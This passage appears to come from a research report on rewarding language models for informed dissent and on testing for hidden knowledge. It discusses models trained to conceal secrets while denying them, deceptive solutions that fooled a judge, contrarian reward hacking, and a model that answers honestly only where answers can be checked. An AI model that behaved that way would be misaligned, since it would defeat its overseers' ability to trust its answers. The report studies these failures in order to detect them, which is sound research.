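Without a check, the overseer can try to keep the predictions ahead of the answers. In the simple model above, making *b* larger than *a* prevents a collapse. Mytsyk and colleagues' single runs fit this, since sycophancy fell further with double weight on predictions than with double weight on information. A developer could also train only the predictions at first, before rewarding any answers. As future work, Mytsyk and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted percentages with the group's actual answers during training. This would reveal a growing gap before it did much damage.

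If predictions matched the group's answers exactly on every question, the false premium would disappear, but so would the reward for an answer that is more common than predicted because respondents have real evidence for it. An overseer would want predictions that are right on average across many questions but do not reflect what individual respondents know.

### Capping the premium

Capping the bonus for unusual answers limits how much they can gain. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus to correct solutions whose reasoning a fixed earlier version of the model would have been unlikely to produce. It compares the bonus only among correct solutions to the same problem and cuts off extreme values. If a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus cannot exceed 0.2, a contrarian answer raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of being correct by less than 20 percentage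 points.

A cap does little if the premium is the whole reward, because GRPO's division scales a small premium back up. A cap can also suppress honest answers. In the earlier Peer Truth Serum example, a match on "bad" paid 5, so a buyer gained by reporting a faulty product. If a cap cuts that payment to 2.5, reporting the fault earns 0.75 on average and hiding it earns 0.88. Capping the premium gives up part of the mechanism's guarantee, because Faltings and colleagues prove that, for a given restriction on how respondents learn from their evidence, their payment rule is essentially the only one that makes honesty optimal.

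### Mixing in questions with known answers

An overseer can also include questions with known answers and reward the model for getting them right, provided the model can't tell which ones they are. Suppose a model is right on 80% of two-choice questions when it answers honestly and 20% when it gives the contrarian answer. A correct answer to a question with a known answer earns a reward of 1, and a contrarian answer to any other question earns the BTS premium of 0.81. While the premium stays at 0.81, questions with known answers must make up more than 57% of training for honest answers to earn more reward than contrarian ones. If the reward for a correct answer is 10 instead, 12% is enough.

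The larger reward would have no effect with standard GRPO, which does the division separately for each question. Rewards of 1 and 10 for a correct answer therefore produce the same update, and labelled questions would have to make up roughly 63% of training. The developer could instead leave out the division, which also improved Ye and colleagues' forecasting model.

Labelled examples of sycophancy need to include users who are right. Ma and colleagues trained models on both examples that called for resisting pressure and examples that called for accepting evidence. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to pressure 26 points less often without becoming worse at using evidence. But resisting pressure and using evidence failed to improve together in seven of the 16 cases. Three of those involved Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in before this training.

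### When false dissent is worth its cost

An overseer who can check objections cheaply may prefer a model that raises too many. Suppose only five of a model's 100 objections to a set of calculations are right. Each real error would cost $1,000 if nobody found it, and checking an objection costs $10. The overseer spends $1,000 and avoids $5,000 in losses. Checking them all is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than $50.

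Wrong dissent may also have benefits that this calculation leaves out. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that even a mistaken challenger frees other people to think for themselves. But her argument is about people who sincerely disagree, and she considers role-played dissent much less effective.

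The defence also depends on the check being reliable as well as cheap. If the overseer in the example wrongly accepts 5% of the 95 false objections, and each mistake costs $1,000, the expected loss from these mistakes is $4,750, which turns a gain of $4,000 into a loss of $750. A program that runs a test or verifies a proof can keep such mistakes rare. An overseer who judges objections by how convincing they sound probably can't, and a model trained to win a premium for disagreement has an incentive to make its objections convincing.

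## Testing whether a dissenting answer reflects hidden knowledge

A model trained on one of these rewards may disagree with the baseline more often than it did before training. That alone doesn't show whether the model is reporting hidden knowledge or giving contrarian answers. For example, if the baseline answers 160 of 200 yes-or-no questions correctly, two models could each disagree with it on 40 of them.

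| | Informed model | Random dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents where the baseline is right (160 questions) | 10 | 32 |
| Dissents where the baseline is wrong (40 questions) | 30 | 8 |
| Share of dissenting answers that are right | 75% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 68% |

The random dissenter picks its 40 questions at random, so the baseline gets about a fifth of them wrong. Both models disagree with the baseline equally often, but the random dissenter mostly adds new errors, while the other model corrects most of the baseline's errors.

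### Scoring dissent on questions with known answers

The overseer can tell the two models apart with labelled questions that it kept out of training. If the baseline's accuracy is *b*, a model dissents on a share *d* of yes-or-no questions and a share *r* of its dissents are right, the model's accuracy is

*b* + *d*(2*r* − 1).

Dissent therefore raises accuracy only when it is right more than half the time. But dissent that is right less often can still reflect knowledge, since random dissent here is right only 20% of the time. A model that is right in 16 of its 40 dissents has an accuracy of 76%, worse than the baseline's 80%. The baseline is right on only 60% of the questions this model disputes and on 85% of the others, so the overseer can use the dissents to choose which answers to recheck. A small test can mislead, because a random dissenter would get at least four of ten dissents right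 about 12% of the time, but at least 16 of 40 less than 1% of the time.

The test also needs enough questions that the baseline gets right. If the overseer chose questions that people usually get wrong, the baseline might be right on only 40 of the 200, and random dissent would be right 80% of the time. Comparing how often a model dissents when the baseline is wrong with how often it dissents when the baseline is right avoids this problem. The informed model dissents on 75% of the questions the baseline gets wrong and 6% of those it gets right, while the random dissenter dissents on 20% of each.

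On yes-or-no questions, a model that has learned to recognise trick questions can also dissent correctly without any knowledge of their subjects. With five options, ruling out the baseline's answer leaves four, so a model that guesses among them will be right a quarter of the time.

### Falsifying the baseline

Another test reverses every baseline answer before showing it to the models. The informed model, if it relies on what it knows, gives the same answers as before and keeps its accuracy of 90%. The random dissenter still follows the displayed answer on 160 questions and contradicts it on 40, so its accuracy falls from 68% to 32%. A model that contradicts everything rises from 20% to 80%. Some movement towards the displayed answer is reasonable, because a baseline is usually evidence, but movement away from it, whichever answer is displayed, indicates a contrarian model.

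A model that never saw the baseline in training may have learned to guess what people believe and say the opposite. To test for this, the overseer can put a false survey result in the prompt.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of methods for getting a model to label statements as true or false without human labels on the task itself. Each school mathematics problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. These methods' labels shifted toward the character's opinion, but the same design would also detect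 a tendency to contradict it.

When the baseline is a user's opinion, the test needs to include both users who are right and users who are wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues' tests lacked this mix. If users are right half the time, a model that always agrees and one that always disagrees both score 50%. The overseer should therefore report separately how often a model accepts correct claims and how often it accepts false ones.

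### Confidence in dissenting answers

A model that dissents because it knows something should have some idea of when it might be wrong. Suppose the informed model gives 95% confidence for 20 of its dissents and 55% for the other 20. If it is well calibrated, 19 of the first group and 11 of the second will be right, for the total of 30 in the table. It would be equally well calibrated if it gave 75% for all 40, but the overseer couldn't use that to decide which dissents to trust. A contrarian that claims 90% confidence and is right 20% of the time fails the calibration test.

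The questions should include some that have no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, on which a model ought to be uncertain. They measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean equally strong verdicts on both kinds of question. Every method that used no labels for these questions stayed below 60%, although some distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones well. According to their summary, one of these methods came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct, so an overseer who looked only at the model's confidence would have mistaken a political leaning for knowledge.

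### Planting the knowledge

The overseer can also give the model the hidden knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction hidden in its prompt. The third gave advice suited to a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

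The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, the third kind of model had to answer questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. All three kinds did far better than the original models, and about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using different techniques.

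The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Using this or a variant in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Both techniques worked poorly for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

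Reading the models' internal activity also helped the auditor, though less. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of readings from the original models, which had never learned the secrets. These generally didn't help and sometimes misled it. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

A test of a reward needs a similar control. Suppose a developer teaches one copy of a model 100 invented facts that contradict the baseline, then trains it to give the baseline's answers when asked. A second copy gets the same training without the facts. The developer then trains both copies on the reward, and the first dissents on 60 of the 100 questions. If the second dissents on five, the reward has mostly brought out the planted facts, but if it also dissents on 60, the reward has taught both copies to disagree. To test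 peer prediction, the developer would have to plant the facts in several of the peers, because the score gives almost no reward for something only one model knows. Qiu and colleagues' recovery experiment came close to this design. Their model had known many of the answers before they trained it to deceive, but the experiment had no matching copy without that knowledge.

Planted secrets may be easier to find than natural ones. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material about the secret, which made the methods that read internal activity look unrealistically good. They later added ten times as much unrelated conversation. They also note that a secret that arises over long training may be spread more widely through a model, and that a few rounds of ordinary conversation might have revealed the planted secrets.

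In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) plant different behaviours in many copies of a model, then train a single add-on that makes all the copies state what they learned. The add-on also works on models whose behaviours came from very different training, and it achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. A reward for new information would have to compete with direct methods like this.

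### Measuring facts a model does not state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how much factual knowledge a model has beyond what its answers show, using facts that nobody planted in the model. It pairs right answers with wrong ones and defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a score taken from the model ranks the right answer higher. An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's outputs, such as the probability of writing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. An internal score can use the model's internal calculations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

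The experiment used roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and another model marked them. If the listed correct answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers had trained the probe on other questions with known answers.

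One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a 76% probability. None of its 1,000 answers was "Volvo Buses", the listed answer. The probe still ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers, so it got all eight pairs right, while the best external score got five.

Across all the questions, the probe measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of cases, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The usual method, taking the most likely next word at each step, gave the right answer 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%, and adding the missing correct answers to the list raised it to 32.0%.

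These results suggest a limit on what the rewards in this report can elicit. GRPO reinforces answers that the model has written, and Mytsyk and colleagues sampled 64 per question. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts will almost never appear in 64, so no reward can reinforce it directly. The rewards are better suited to knowledge that a model already reports some of the time, as SmolLM3 did under pressure from users.

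Training can still help indirectly by teaching a model to search its memory better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts, by about one percentage point for gpt-oss-20B, so by default they had been recalling less than they could. Rewarding correct answers during training also improved recall.

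A probe could also help explain new dissents that appear after a model is trained on the reward. Before that training, the overseer would run the probe and record the questions on which it ranked the right answer first. If the model's new correct dissents fall mostly on those questions, the reward has probably brought out knowledge the model already had. If new dissents are just as common on the other questions, the model is more likely just being contrarian. But training the probe requires known answers, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only fairly small models because the method takes a lot of compute.

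### Labels that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) tries to bring out a model's knowledge without a crowd, a baseline or any correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label a set of claims as true or false so that the labels predict one another. If *x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ its label, the score for a set of labels *D* is

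*U*(*D*) = *α* Σᵢ ln P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − *I*(*D*).

The probabilities come from the model itself, *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The developers then train the model on the final labels.

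The first part of ICM's score resembles peer prediction, with the other labels as peers, but it doesn't subtract a first prediction, so labelling every claim "true" can score well. To prevent this, ICM relies on rules, such as that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules on one set of questions, the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

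The table shows the accuracy of Llama models using different sets of labels.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (one person's label each) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

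The last task is the most relevant here because people are poor at it. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, but the correct answers were known from the writers' own descriptions of themselves. ICM thus brought out an ability that human labels would have hidden. However, ICM did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality.

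Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. In the first version of the paper, they had reported that a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained this way beat its human-supervised counterpart in 60% of comparisons. They replaced that experiment in the revised version and made the more modest claim above.

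Later work raised doubts about how much of this comes from coherence. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correct ones. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100%. A clearer presentation of the task was enough to bring out much of the apparent hidden knowledge. On the blog posts, they measured about 75% accuracy with no examples, compared with about 65% in Wen and colleagues' experiment. This higher starting accuracy left little for ICM to bring out.

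They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information, because its consistency rule grouped answers to a question by whether they were actually true. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal that others were false too. When they ran the published ICM program on the task of choosing between replies, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46%. An overseer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop the program. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten more points, while the simple methods mostly gained less or nothing. They did not test ICM itself at that size. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the ICM paper, also worked on this critique.

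A more basic problem is that false beliefs can also be coherent. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer the opinions of assigned personas, such as people from particular countries. On a survey of global opinion, ICM's labels worked as well as the real ones, giving 71.7% accuracy compared with 71.2% for the real labels. Searching for coherent labels can therefore identify a point of view as readily as a fact. Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness in related methods. When they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

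*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) scores a group of solutions by how much more probable they are together than separately, a subtraction that ICM lacks. It used a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters, and honest solutions by GPT-5 scored higher than deceptive ones that had fooled the same judge when it graded them directly. Like Qiu and colleagues' results, this shows that such a score can detect deception, but it doesn't show that the score can detect a mistake that all the solutions share.

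### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues state their theorems using causal influence diagrams, which show facts about the world as circles, an agent's decisions as squares and its reward as a diamond. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision means the agent sees that information before choosing. If the overseer can't observe a fact, there is no arrow from the fact to the reward, and feedback can depend only on the overseer's guess about it.

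One example is a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly, but would miss subtle faults in some other code. During training, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" always lead to the same answer. A training method that uses only the model's behaviour and does not otherwise favour one goal could therefore produce a model with either. A model with the second goal would repeat the engineer's mistakes on the code with subtle faults. The theorem generalises this to any evaluator that is perfect in training but makes mistakes elsewhere.

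Some of the assumptions make the problem easier than it really is, namely that the model and the overseer divide the world into the same variables, that the model is never mistaken about what it observes, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. The most important assumption is that the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. A real learning algorithm may favour simpler or more familiar behaviour, which could make honesty more or less likely. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that training will usually fail. It also doesn't cover methods that use a model's internal activity, such as probes.

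The theorem concerns a reward for matching an evaluator's best guess, so it doesn't apply directly to peer prediction or BTS. But its proof rests on a more general lemma that covers any reward. If two goals lead to the same best behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that favours neither may produce an agent with the wrong one. Suppose the peers are fixed models that are right about every training question. "Report what you believe" and "report what well-informed peers would say" could then earn the same reward on every question, and they would lead to different answers only where the peers share a mistake. Peer-based rewards therefore replace the goal of matching the evaluator with the goal of matching the peers, which still competes with honesty. The lemma considers a single agent, so it would need extending to cover models that train together,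 where each one's reward depends on how the others change.

Friedl and colleagues also explain that the incentive proofs for such schemes don't show that a model will stay honest once the rewards stop. The methods they cite, including the Bayesian Truth Serum from Prelec's 2004 paper, make honesty the best choice for someone who will be rewarded for their answers. A deployed language model usually receives no reward for its answers, so the overseer needs training to instill a habit of honesty that continues without one.

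### Questions the overseer cannot check

The same ambiguity limits the tests in this section. A model that gives its best answer wherever someone could check it, and repeats or contradicts the baseline everywhere else, would pass every test that uses known answers, no matter how many such questions were added.

Even without any such strategy, success on checkable questions may not transfer to other questions, because the two kinds tend to differ. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. An overseer would need correct answers to find out how well the probe had transferred. Canavan and colleagues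 warn that on real tasks without such answers, a method could fail unnoticed until the failure became catastrophic.

Better evidence would come from questions that the overseer who sets the reward cannot check but someone else can. A developer could have people with no medical training set the baseline and the reward on medical questions, and keep doctors' verified answers hidden until the end. The blog-post task had this structure. The developer could then repeat the test with harder questions and a larger gap in expertise. If the model's dissents are right 75% of the time at every level, that is some reason to expect the same rate on questions slightly beyond those tested. If the rate falls steadily towards that of random dissent, the overseer has no reason to trust dissents on still harder questions.

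An overseer can also record a model's answers to questions that nobody can settle yet, such as whether an unreplicated experiment will replicate, and score them years later. If the model were as good as the informed one in the table, it would take few dissents to distinguish it from a model that dissents at random. With a baseline that is right 80% of the time, a random dissenter would get six or more of ten dissents right less than 1% of the time. But the model may recognise that someone will eventually check these questions, so its answers still can't show how it responds to questions that nobody will ever check.
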